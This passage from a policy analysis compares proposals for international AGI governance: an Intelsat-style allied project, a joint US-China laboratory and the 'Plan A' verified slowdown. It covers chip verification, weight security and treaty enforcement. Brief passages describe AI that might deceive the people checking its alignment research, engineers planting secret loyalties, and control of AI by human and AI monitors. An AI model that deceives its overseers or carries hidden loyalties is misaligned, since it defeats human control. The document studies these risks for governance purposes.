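| Countries holding all the equity | 52% |

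In the first two cases, the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes without any other country. Only the requirement that six of the nine founders agree would restrain it. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits that condition and requires only the two-thirds vote. Under that text, US allies might have no power at all if the project had not yet attracted any ordinary members.

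### Which AI work stays outside

A monopoly on all advanced AI would ban useful systems along with dangerous ones and turn the whole industry against the project. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* therefore recommends a narrower one. It would cover only very large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technology, such as engineered pathogens. The draft treaty sets the size threshold at 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

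Companies outside the project could keep building other kinds of AI. Governments would pay for systems that help people cope with rapid change, such as AI that forecasts events, analyses policy or finds agreements that leave both sides better off. Some of these would be useful even if a rival had them. They would also make countries outside the project richer and better informed, which would give them less reason to build AGI themselves.

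One way to enforce the limit is to require permission for every large training run, with regular tests during the run or inspectors inside the company. Another is to allow large runs but make it illegal to improve the automation of AI research. Forethought thinks either could work, because few companies can afford such runs, and those that can would still make large profits from permitted AI.

It is hard to decide which systems count. A model that writes good software can also help to write the software that trains the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic already do their own research with the models they sell, so they might have to make their main products worse to comply. Outsiders could also adapt a permitted model for forbidden work. Forethought recognises both problems and is unsure whether anyone can solve them.

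### What outsiders would receive

A country would be in good standing if it could show that it had not trained a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked a member. It would then receive part of the project's profits and the right to buy access to some of the project's models. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources, which might include resources in space. Countries that refused could not trade AI or AI-made products with members.

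China has about a sixth of the world's people, so its share of the reserved equity would be only about 1%. It could buy more by joining, but it would compete with every other ordinary member for the 23% on sale and would not have a founder's say over major decisions. In the model of prize-sharing discussed earlier, even 40% was not always enough to stop a follower from rushing. One per cent of a vast fortune might make every Chinese citizen much richer, but a government that expects to come close to winning the race is unlikely to drop out in exchange for it.

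China's government could value the promise to respect the country's sovereignty more than the money, but that is also the promise a winning project could most easily break.

### How Intelsat worked

The design draws heavily on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. A satellite network was one answer, because America led in that technology. The telephone company AT&T already wanted to build one, but its system would mainly have served rich countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government wanted a network that served developing countries too, partly to keep them from becoming communist.

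In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the satellite network with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. Members put up capital, paid for the service they used, received a return on their investment, and got free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

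Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. Important decisions needed 12.5% on top of the American share, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

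The allies accepted American control because the agreement was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, giving Europe more bargaining power in the next negotiation, and that is what happened.

| | Agreement signed in 1964 | Agreement in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | No more than 40% |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
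| Separate regional networks | Forbidden | Possible, through a set procedure |

Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade before losing ground to regional networks and undersea cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

The most useful lesson for AGI is how quickly Intelsat was set up. It took only two years to get from the American law to a signed agreement, mainly because a small group negotiated first and left the hardest questions for later. Intelsat also shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control voluntarily. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory and needed other countries to accept ground stations on their territory.

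### Where the comparison fails

Forethought describes several differences between satellites and AGI. Governments paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled the rockets, whereas private companies have most of the chips and talent behind AI. Satellites had military uses, but the armed forces could build separate classified systems. Separating military from civilian uses would be much harder with AGI, because a model that could do almost any mental work could also design weapons or plan a war. America would therefore have more reason to keep AGI from its allies than it had with satellites.

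The United States depends on its allies for chips, which gives them more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964. But they may lose that power once the United States has enough chips to build AGI.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on the transfer of control. Intelsat's other members expected the American lead to shrink before they renegotiated, and they won more control in the talks of 1969 to 1971. If AGI sets off an intelligence explosion, whoever controls it may extend their lead instead. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Five years could be far too long, because by then the country in control might have no reason to negotiate. The first agreement would need to give the allies enough power to protect themselves until the second.

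The Soviet Union launched a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small and would have endangered nobody even if it had succeeded, whereas a second AGI project could cause a disaster that kills people in every country.

### A race at the border

The proposed project would be a coalition whose members share costs, votes and technology and stop racing one another. For countries outside it, the project would be a champion, because its members would also pool their chips to stay ahead of China. That is the usual aim of people who back the United States to win. Belfield states this aim explicitly and considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable".

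So the project would probably replace the race within the bloc with one between the bloc and outsiders. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that an Intelsat for AGI would not by itself stop others from building a rival. It would need agreements or pressure to do that. The race would end only if outsiders accepted good standing or could not keep up. Chinese models are only several months behind American ones, so there is little reason to expect China to be as weak a rival as Intersputnik was to Intelsat, unless much tighter export controls widen the gap.

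A race between two blocs could still be safer than a race between many companies. With fewer developers competing closely for the lead, each could take more care. But the two sides would also have more at stake. The danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe would remain too, because adding Germany and Japan to the American project would not change what it could do to China.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) accepts much of this. If outsiders expect the first AGI project to rule the world, they are more likely to steal its models, cut corners on safety or bomb its data centres. The paper therefore recommends giving outsiders large benefits and believable guarantees. In the invented example above, the merged project had a lead of 0.4 and China's enmity was 0.8. If such offers halved that enmity, the project could be completely safe.

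Belfield gives another reason why including allies might reassure China. A president who wanted to launch a surprise attack with AI would have to keep the plan secret from several governments and companies, or persuade them to help. A joint project also has to tell its members when it will train a model and how it has tested that model. It could share some of this information with China and eventually let inspectors in.

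This is an advantage over a secret national programme, but a smaller one over today's companies, which already publish test results and compete in public. It also works only if the allies learn enough to notice an attack. Under Belfield's plan, the main data centres would be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security.

### Could anyone take over the project?

The governing board of the first AGI project would choose the principles its AI follows. Forethought argues that if that AI quickly became superintelligent, the project could become the world's government, whether or not anyone had planned it. Power might pass to the chief executive if the project were a private company, or to a president if it were a national one. A coalition is safer because the other governments can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

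The allies have good reason to want more than a promise of this. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but had no say in its decisions and, after the war, no access to the bomb. Forethought's design therefore gives the founders physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and split the key among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

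These safeguards are weaker than they sound. The encryption protects stored weights, but a working copy generally has to be decrypted in the data centre that runs it, and half the data centres would be in the United States. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States might not tolerate foreign kill switches. It suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The allies could then destroy their share of the project's computing power, but the United States would keep the rest.

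A switch that any one founder could use creates another problem, since a careless or hostile government could halt the project at a dangerous time. To avoid this, Bostrom suggests that each country regularly send the data centres a signed message, and that the centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. Only a large enough group of countries could then stop the project.

None of this protects the founders from the people who build the AI. The project would hire one or more companies, whose engineers would understand the models far better than any board of governors. An engineer could give a model a secret loyalty. The founders would need their own experts inside each company, with access to the training process as well as the finished model.

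### What would be lost without competition

Competition makes products cheaper and better, and a monopoly on AGI would lose some of that benefit. It would also mean fewer attempts at a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Belfield worries that a single approach to training could have unforeseen faults, which every company using the project's models would inherit.

Supporters can answer that the monopoly is narrow and temporary. Companies could still compete to adapt the project's models and to build permitted ones. That competition would protect customers reasonably well, but it wouldn't replace a second group of researchers who could catch the first group's mistakes. Forethought mentions an arrangement in which several developers remain, but each needs a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would preserve more independent expertise than a merger while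 still letting the central body halt development.

Bostrom would go further and leave AGI to companies whose shares people and governments anywhere could buy, including those of rival powers. A Chinese fund with a large stake in an American developer would have something to lose by sabotaging it. Existing property law would protect investors, and the plan could start without a treaty.

Shares are a weaker guarantee than Bostrom's comparison with ordinary property suggests. The American government could seize the company, or forbid it to sell its best systems abroad, just when they mattered most. Bostrom proposes treaties, foreign data centres and kill switches to prevent this, but these bring back several of the international project's difficulties. He also accepts that China would probably keep its own programme for now, even if it owned shares.

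### Would governments agree to it?

If costs follow their trend, the largest AI training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A 52% stake in a project of that size would cost the United States at least $520 billion, and the other eight founders would have to find $150 billion. Bostrom doubts that many governments could afford to take part. He also thinks AI companies would rather pursue AGI themselves than accept contract work from a new international body.

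The United States would gain other countries' money and talent, and a secure supply of chips. If these were not enough to persuade it, its allies could refuse to supply chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or threaten to set up their own project. This would be a serious risk for them, because several rely on American troops for defence. Forethought says the threats might not need to be very believable, since the plan asks the United States to give up so little. However, the allies gain less from joining when the United States gives up less.

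American leaders who expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet would have little reason to accept even these limits. If they expected an intelligence explosion, they might offer far more for their allies' help, and the allies might take greater risks to get a vote. Forethought thinks the project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to expect something like electricity or the internet.

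Fear of an intelligence explosion could also push the United States to act alone. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* reports. The allied plan also depends on keeping the best chips from countries that refuse to cooperate, but the United States has since loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

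In a footnote to Forethought's version of the project, the author writes that they have grown more hesitant about it, because a software-driven intelligence explosion may be milder than expected and companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought does not plan to continue this line of research, but it still sees value in having a detailed plan ready in case a crisis suddenly changes what governments will accept.

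## A joint laboratory for the United States and China

A Western-led project would exclude China, which would probably keep racing. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, propose that the American and Chinese governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, so that both countries get transformative AI at the same time.

### Why a close race might favour a truce

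In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, should probably run. If both start ten miles away and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

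A calculation shows when this reasoning works. If the status quo is worth 0, winning 1 and losing −3, a state with a 50% chance of winning expects −1 from the race, so it prefers a truce. At 80% it expects 0.2 and prefers to race. Both states want a truce only if neither has more than a 75% chance of winning. If the risk of war or of losing control of AI lowers the expected value of racing by 0.4 for each state, the limit rises to 85%. But if losing is no worse than winning is good, and the race adds no such risks, no odds would let both states gain from a truce.

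In this calculation, the two states together lose the same amount from racing however close they are. Closeness helps because neither is far enough ahead to refuse a truce. But while closeness makes the leader more willing to stop, it makes the laggard less willing. This is why Stafford and Trager found that a laggard just behind the leader would reject their bargain, which guaranteed that the leader would reach transformative AI first. A joint laboratory offers the laggard more, since both states would reach it together.

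The more common reaction to a close race is to speed up, and there is a good reason for that too. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, with decisiveness set to 6, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 65% if the two are level, but only from 95% to 97% if it is already 0.5 ahead. Speed is therefore most valuable to each state when the race is closest, even though both would be better off without the race. Goldstein and Salib agree that a runner who can't cancel the race should "run like mad". A close race gives both states a reason to seek a truce, but no reason to slow down before they have one.

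Goldstein and Salib also consider a race with no finish line, in which each increase in a country's lead is worth more than the one before. An AI 5% better than the rival's might make a country 5% more likely to win a war, while one 10% better might make it 20% more likely. They argue that the first steps away from a tie are then the least valuable, and that the rival can cancel them by spending as much. This argument is less convincing if AI speeds up AI research, because a first step that is worth little by itself could start a lead that keeps growing, and the rival might not catch up in time.

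The United States was ahead in the real race. Goldstein and Salib thought in 2025 that the best public Chinese model was a generation behind, and American models still led in 2026. If American leaders expect export controls to widen that gap, the parity argument gives them little reason to agree to a truce now.

### From shared models to a shared laboratory

Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because AI has too many peaceful uses. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up the medicines and wealth it might bring. They prefer sharing, because the leading country can let its rival catch up at almost no expense by handing over a copy of its best model. But either country could hand over an inferior model and secretly keep a better one.

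The joint laboratory is their answer. As long as nobody else has a better model, neither country needs to worry about what the other is hiding. The two articles together describe the following arrangement:

1. A leading American company and a leading Chinese one merge their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. The example is OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek".
2. Both governments direct their AI investment to the laboratory. It offers the highest pay and acquires the world's largest stock of computing power.
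3. An American and a Chinese chief executive run it together. The two countries have equal control and receive equal shares of the profits through taxes.
4. The laboratory trains one base model. It then fine-tunes two versions, which means training each one further to suit a country's politics and values.
5. The countries split inference compute, the computing power used to run models, roughly equally.

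If two companies merged, the others would keep racing. The joint laboratory would have to stay ahead of Google, Anthropic and every other Chinese developer while two governments shared control of it. The governments could give it first claim on new chips, but the American government would then be holding back companies it has promised to help win.

Fine-tuning could also start a new race. Two models that predict text almost equally well can differ greatly in ability because of their later training, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 did. If each country did that training in secret, two versions of the same base model could end up with very different abilities. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to do the later training that adds the most ability itself and leave only the political and cultural adjustments to each country.

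### Equal models and unequal computing power

Goldstein and Salib point out that having the world's best model is little help to a country whose rival can run 10,000 times as many copies. Suppose states A and B have the same model for military research, but A can run 10 million copies and B can run only 1,000. A can investigate far more ideas at once. How much this matters depends on how well the work divides among many researchers.

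| How research output grows | A's output compared with B's | Time B needs to match one year of A's work |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of copies | 10,000 times | 10,000 years |
| With its square root | 100 times | 100 years |
| With its fourth root | 10 times | 10 years |

Even in the last row, where extra copies add little, A could design several generations of weapons while B designed one. A could also use its copies to improve the model itself, so the models would not stay equal for long.

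The United States has roughly ten times as much computing power as China, by the estimate cited earlier. If America has 10 units and China has 1, splitting everything equally would give each 5.5 and require America to hand over 45% of its computing power. Goldstein and Salib don't specify whether the split would cover all computing power or only the laboratory's share. If the laboratory took 2 of America's units and split them equally, the totals would be 9 and 2, and America could still run many more copies than China. The smaller transfer is more politically plausible but does much less to preserve the balance. Either transfer would require the United States to give China the kind of chips its export controls restrict.

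The two countries would also have to agree on where to put the chips. America could switch off China's share if those chips were in the United States, but if they were in China, China could seize them for secret projects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices attached to AI chips that could solve this by enforcing agreed rules. With these devices, a state could run a shared model privately but not extract its weights or remove its safeguards, and the other state could not take the model back. The devices could also block a new model until its developer had shared it.

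The same paper warns that equal shares of AI would not prevent every shift in the balance of power. A country with more factories could turn the same drone design into a larger army. Equal shares would also be a big change from today, when America has most of the computing power, so American leaders may not see them as preserving the status quo.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to share control of atomic technology. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every atomic activity that might threaten world security, and to license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority would have been allowed to carry out research on atomic explosives.

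In a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch insisted that the Authority must be "the world's leader" in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would also have to stay at the frontier, but it would have no monopoly, which makes inspection harder. Under Baruch's plan, a dangerous plant run by anyone other than the Authority was a violation, whatever its owner intended. An inspector who found a large AI training run outside the joint laboratory would have to judge whether it could produce a better model than the laboratory's.

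Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet proposal five days after Baruch's speech. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, sets out the main differences between the two plans.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Order | International control, then disarmament | A ban on atomic weapons, then control |
| Existing bombs | Disposal once control is working | Destruction within three months of an agreement |
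| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Punishing violators | No country can use its UN veto | The veto remains |

Neither order was safe for both countries. If America destroyed its bombs first, it had no guarantee that the Soviet Union would then accept inspection. Under the order America proposed, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium supplies at the start while America kept making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its secrets about its uranium and about its scientific progress (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

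In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the plan was one-sided and meant to secure a monopoly for one country (UN Security Council, *Official Records, Second Year, No. 14, 106th meeting*, 1947). He also objected to losing the veto. Soviet officials thought international ownership would interfere in their country's internal affairs, and a Soviet adviser expected the controlling body to be American in practice. Inspectors might also find targets for an American attack.

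The commission approved a report based largely on the American plan in December 1946, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the talks never recovered. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had so many problems that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that he accepted the idea of permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, but he may only have wanted to appear reasonable. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb. President Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

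Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the changes that might have made a deal possible, because equals could more easily have found a symmetrical bargain. They also note that many American officials expected to keep their lead and so worried too little about an arms race. This gives the parity argument some support, though one failed negotiation can't show that equality would have been enough.

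### Which obstacles would return

A joint laboratory would avoid part of the quarrel over disarmament, since neither country would have to destroy anything. But one side would still have to go first. America could not take back the research secrets it had shared if China then withdrew, and China would have to reveal its own projects before it knew whether America would deliver the chips. Exchanging a little at a time would reduce the risk to each side, but it might be too slow for a fast-moving race.

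Inspection would also be a problem again, because a check thorough enough to rule out secret projects might expose military ones. Zaidi and Dafoe think AI is harder to monitor than atomic weapons.

Equal control would avoid the American majority that the Soviets complained about, but it would also let each country block any punishment for its own violations. Baruch's critics thought the veto hardly mattered, because the only real responses to a great power that broke the treaty would be to end cooperation or go to war. The members of a joint laboratory would have the same choices if one of them broke the agreement.

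Private owners would resist much more strongly than they did in 1946. Mining companies lobbied Baruch against international ownership of uranium mines, and he softened that part of the plan. Governments already controlled most other atomic work then, whereas companies now own the leading AI systems and sell them to the public.

### Secret projects and leaks

Goldstein and Salib expect the most powerful systems to need huge, conspicuous data centres. They also think inspectors could mostly ignore weaker models, as long as they were sure the joint laboratory had the most powerful ones. Their precedent is New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear forces and allowed inspections. The inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

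Unlike a secret missile programme, a secret AI project could start with the joint laboratory's latest model and what the country's own staff had learned there, so it would need only a modest improvement to get ahead. If even a short lead could be decisive, as people who want America to win often argue, inspectors would have to find the project very quickly.

Sharing would also spread military knowledge. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers, because the aim is for both to advance together. But the staff might learn about chip designs, or about weaknesses in each country's defence computer systems. Officials may not know which facts are dangerous to share. In August 1945 General Groves, who ran the American bomb project and was strict about secrecy, supported publishing an official account of it, to justify the project's cost and to mark out what could be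 released. He also believed, wrongly, that the account would be of little use to the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, which helped the Soviet bomb project.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests a narrower kind of cooperation. It cites American engagement with the Soviet Union over permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Making Soviet weapons safer also made the United States safer. Sharing similar protections for AI would give away less than a joint laboratory would, but it would not end the race.

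### One model, two ideas of safety

The American think tank ITIF argues that the United States and China can cooperate on technical safety without having the same laws. Its *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) recommends joint research, incident reports and tests in which experts try to make models misbehave. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries.

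Separate laboratories can do all this and still disagree about when a model is safe enough, but a joint laboratory that trains a single base model has to decide. If both governments must approve each large training run, the more cautious one sets the pace, and outside companies may catch up. If runs continue unless both agree to stop, the less cautious government sets the pace. Requiring both to approve is safer while the laboratory is well ahead, but Goldstein and Salib's plan depends on keeping that lead, so the more cautious government would be under pressure to approve.

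A shared model could also make an alignment failure worse. A hidden fault in the base model could appear in both countries' versions, including those used by their armed forces, whereas two rival systems might have different faults. With no race between them, the two countries would have more time to look for such faults. They would also need researchers with no stake in the laboratory's success to help find them.

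### Everyone else

Other countries would see the laboratory as a champion backed by both superpowers. Goldstein and Salib explain how America and China would avoid dominating each other, but not what would stop them from dominating everyone else. Baruch's plan at least proposed to spread dangerous nuclear plants and materials around the world. Splitting AI equally between two countries would not give Japan or India that protection, and America's allies might wonder whether it would still defend them against China.

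Some of those allies could obstruct the project, which would depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. They could also resent being left out. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the American secretary of state offended Britain and France in late 1945 by negotiating directly with the Soviet Union over atomic energy. America and China could offer other countries benefits or votes, but each added vote would complicate a plan based on equality between the two.

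The US and Chinese governments have agreed to two steps that fall far short of a joint laboratory, and neither requires them to share models or chips. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

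Cold War precedents may not persuade Chinese officials to go further. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing where the writer brought up American and Soviet coordination on nuclear weapons, and a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

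## Plan A: a verified US–China slowdown

The United States and China could also end their race without merging any laboratories, by agreeing on how fast each may develop AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, follows such an agreement year by year. The AI Futures Project, which created it, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Each country keeps its own AI companies, but both accept the same limits and open their research to each other. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

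American leaders in the scenario are unusually wise, while everyone else behaves as they normally would and cheats if it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why China might agree to the slowdown. Chinese leaders also fear that AI is moving too fast, and because they are losing the race, an enforced tie would improve their position.

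Plan A's creators do not expect it to happen. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually put the chance at 3–15%. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators, gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo also sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

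### Counting the chips

The agreement has to work even if both sides are trying to cheat. It therefore starts with chips, which are easier to count than ideas:

1. **New chips.** Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these companies to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to check.
2. **Existing chips.** Each country declares what it has. Most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are hard to hide. Sales records help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.
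3. **Licensed data centres.** Both countries move their chips to approved sites, which the other side's auditors can enter.
4. **Monitoring equipment.** Devices at these sites show both governments what the chips are doing. The equipment would take one to two years to prepare.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, large training runs need fast connections between groups of chips, so inspectors could prevent them by limiting those connections. Inspectors could also measure how much power and network traffic samples of harmless work use, then monitor from outside the building for anything different.

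*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, in principle using parts already on sale. Confidential data would stay inside the data centres, but guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had wired the devices incorrectly. According to the interview summary, the initial cost would be in the single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

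*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They have not yet made that effort. Friedman points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

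Governments could start sooner by using human inspectors instead of waiting for monitoring devices to be finished. *An international AI slowdown is ready* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to staff messages, code and records of computer use. This would expose many more secrets than the devices would, so the main benefit of finishing the devices is privacy. Concerns about privacy may determine whether either government lets the inspectors in.

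### What a country could do with the missing 1.5%

AI chips are usually counted by how many Nvidia H100s would provide the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, so accounting for 98.5% of them would leave 42,000 missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 16 times 42,000, and sales records will not show where the smuggled chips went. Inspectors would have to find nearly all of them in some other way to reach 98.5% today.

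Chips that have already been smuggled matter less as China's total stock grows. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and a secret Chinese project has about 500,000. If those 500,000 are 1.5% of China's chips, China has 33 million, and the 660,000 already smuggled would be 2% of its stock. The 98.5% estimate is therefore more plausible for 2029 than for today, provided that governments stop most smuggling before then.

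In the scenario, about half of the world's chips do AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has. One reader asked why that project would need more than ten years to make the progress that an open race would have made in about one year. The AI Futures Project answered that progress depends mainly on computing power. The table shows how much this answer depends on the strength of that relationship. The last column uses the scenario's estimate that, in an open race, superintelligence would follow two months after AI that outperforms the top human experts.

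| How research speed grows | Time for the secret project to make a year's progress | Time to get from top-expert AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to computing power | 200 years | 33 years |
| With its square root | 14 years | 2.4 years |
| With its fourth root | 3.8 years | 7.5 months |

The estimate of more than a decade is close to the square-root row. If extra chips help less than the square root implies, hidden chips are much more dangerous. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says its team members had different intuitions.

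The last column shows why a stolen model would be worse than a hidden data centre. The plan therefore keeps model weights secret and limits the data leaving research sites to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a trillion-parameter model stored in two terabytes could be stolen over the network in 23 days, although Alexander writes that it would take decades. Unless someone noticed the theft, the limit would protect only models hundreds of times larger. Someone could notice, because the sites would publish a copy of everything they sent out, but a thief could try to hide the weights in ordinary traffic.

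### A ceiling that rises and then stops

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
| 2030 | The monitoring system is ready |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models, up to a common ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Progress stops at about the level of the top human experts |
| About 2040 | People hand some powers to AI that they trust, and superintelligence follows |

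The plan stops at top-expert AI because the AI Futures Project thinks people could still control it without having solved alignment. The AI would work inside guarded data centres, watched by people and other companies' AI systems. Companies would use it for alignment research, which they would check carefully at first in case the AI was trying to deceive them. When one reader doubted that people could control millions of such systems, a member of the group replied that if they couldn't, the pause should come at a lower capability level.

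After the pause, the first powers to pass to AI would include control of nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use them in a coup. Elected and party leaders would still make ordinary policy. Alexander adds that 2040 is not a deadline, and that people should wait until 2100 if the trusted AI advises it.

A variant called Plan S would stop AI development for much longer. The AI Futures Project takes it seriously but fears that the agreement would collapse before anyone had solved alignment. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about 30 years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. A longer pause would also give a secret project more time to succeed, and chips would keep improving until a dangerous system could run on a few hidden computers. The group estimates, in a figure Friedman cites, that Plan A has about a 48% chance of collapsing or being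 seriously weakened within ten years. If that is right, even a ten-year plan is risky, and a pause that has to last for decades is a poor bet.

### Why publish the research

The two governments need to see each other's research to enforce the ceiling, but they could keep the research from everyone else. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four options and very roughly estimates how much new knowledge about algorithms would leak to secret projects.

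| Option | What people outside can see | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and experiments | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, and researchers cannot leave the site | 14% |
| Shutdown | There is no new large-scale research | Nothing to leak |

The AI Futures Project prefers the first option, even though that option leaks the most, because the Project worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If research stays secret, the only experts who can advise a regulator on a new technique work for the companies that want to use it. Publication would let academics and rival companies look for mistakes, and many more people could work on alignment using the latest models. It would also expose anyone who trained a model to be secretly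 loyal to a company or government. According to the subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, we could learn what's scary and stop doing it.

Publication should also weaken the race between companies. Many researchers want AI to keep reasoning in readable words so that people can check it. But each company has a reason to explore faster, unreadable methods in case a rival does so first. If every company could immediately copy the results, that reason would mostly disappear. Gan's model of three laboratories supports this.

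Model weights would stay secret because anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards. Companies would dislike the rest of the plan, since algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. They might also avoid tests that could make their models look bad in public. The AI Futures Project says Plan A could work with filtered transparency instead.

### Punishing a country that leaves

In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize China's data centres, and China would destroy its chips before they arrived. America would likewise destroy its own chips in Mongolia. Neither country could therefore leave the deal and race ahead with the chips it had accumulated. The AI Futures Project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The threat of sabotage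 becomes part of the treaty because each country deliberately puts its data centres within its rival's reach.

The threat could make a crisis worse. Friedman points out that a government that feared losing its data centres might act first, or destroy them after a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a missile launch shows up on radar, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a new AI system was dangerous. A country could also destroy the chips to gain an advantage. Suppose the two economies are the same size, and losing AI would cut America's output by 40% and China's by 20%. China would be poorer afterwards, but its economy would be a third larger than America's.

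The plan calls for many more data centres, which would speed up a new race if they survived the end of the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, another of the creators, thinks building them is wise only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and the threat to destroy the data centres are reliable.

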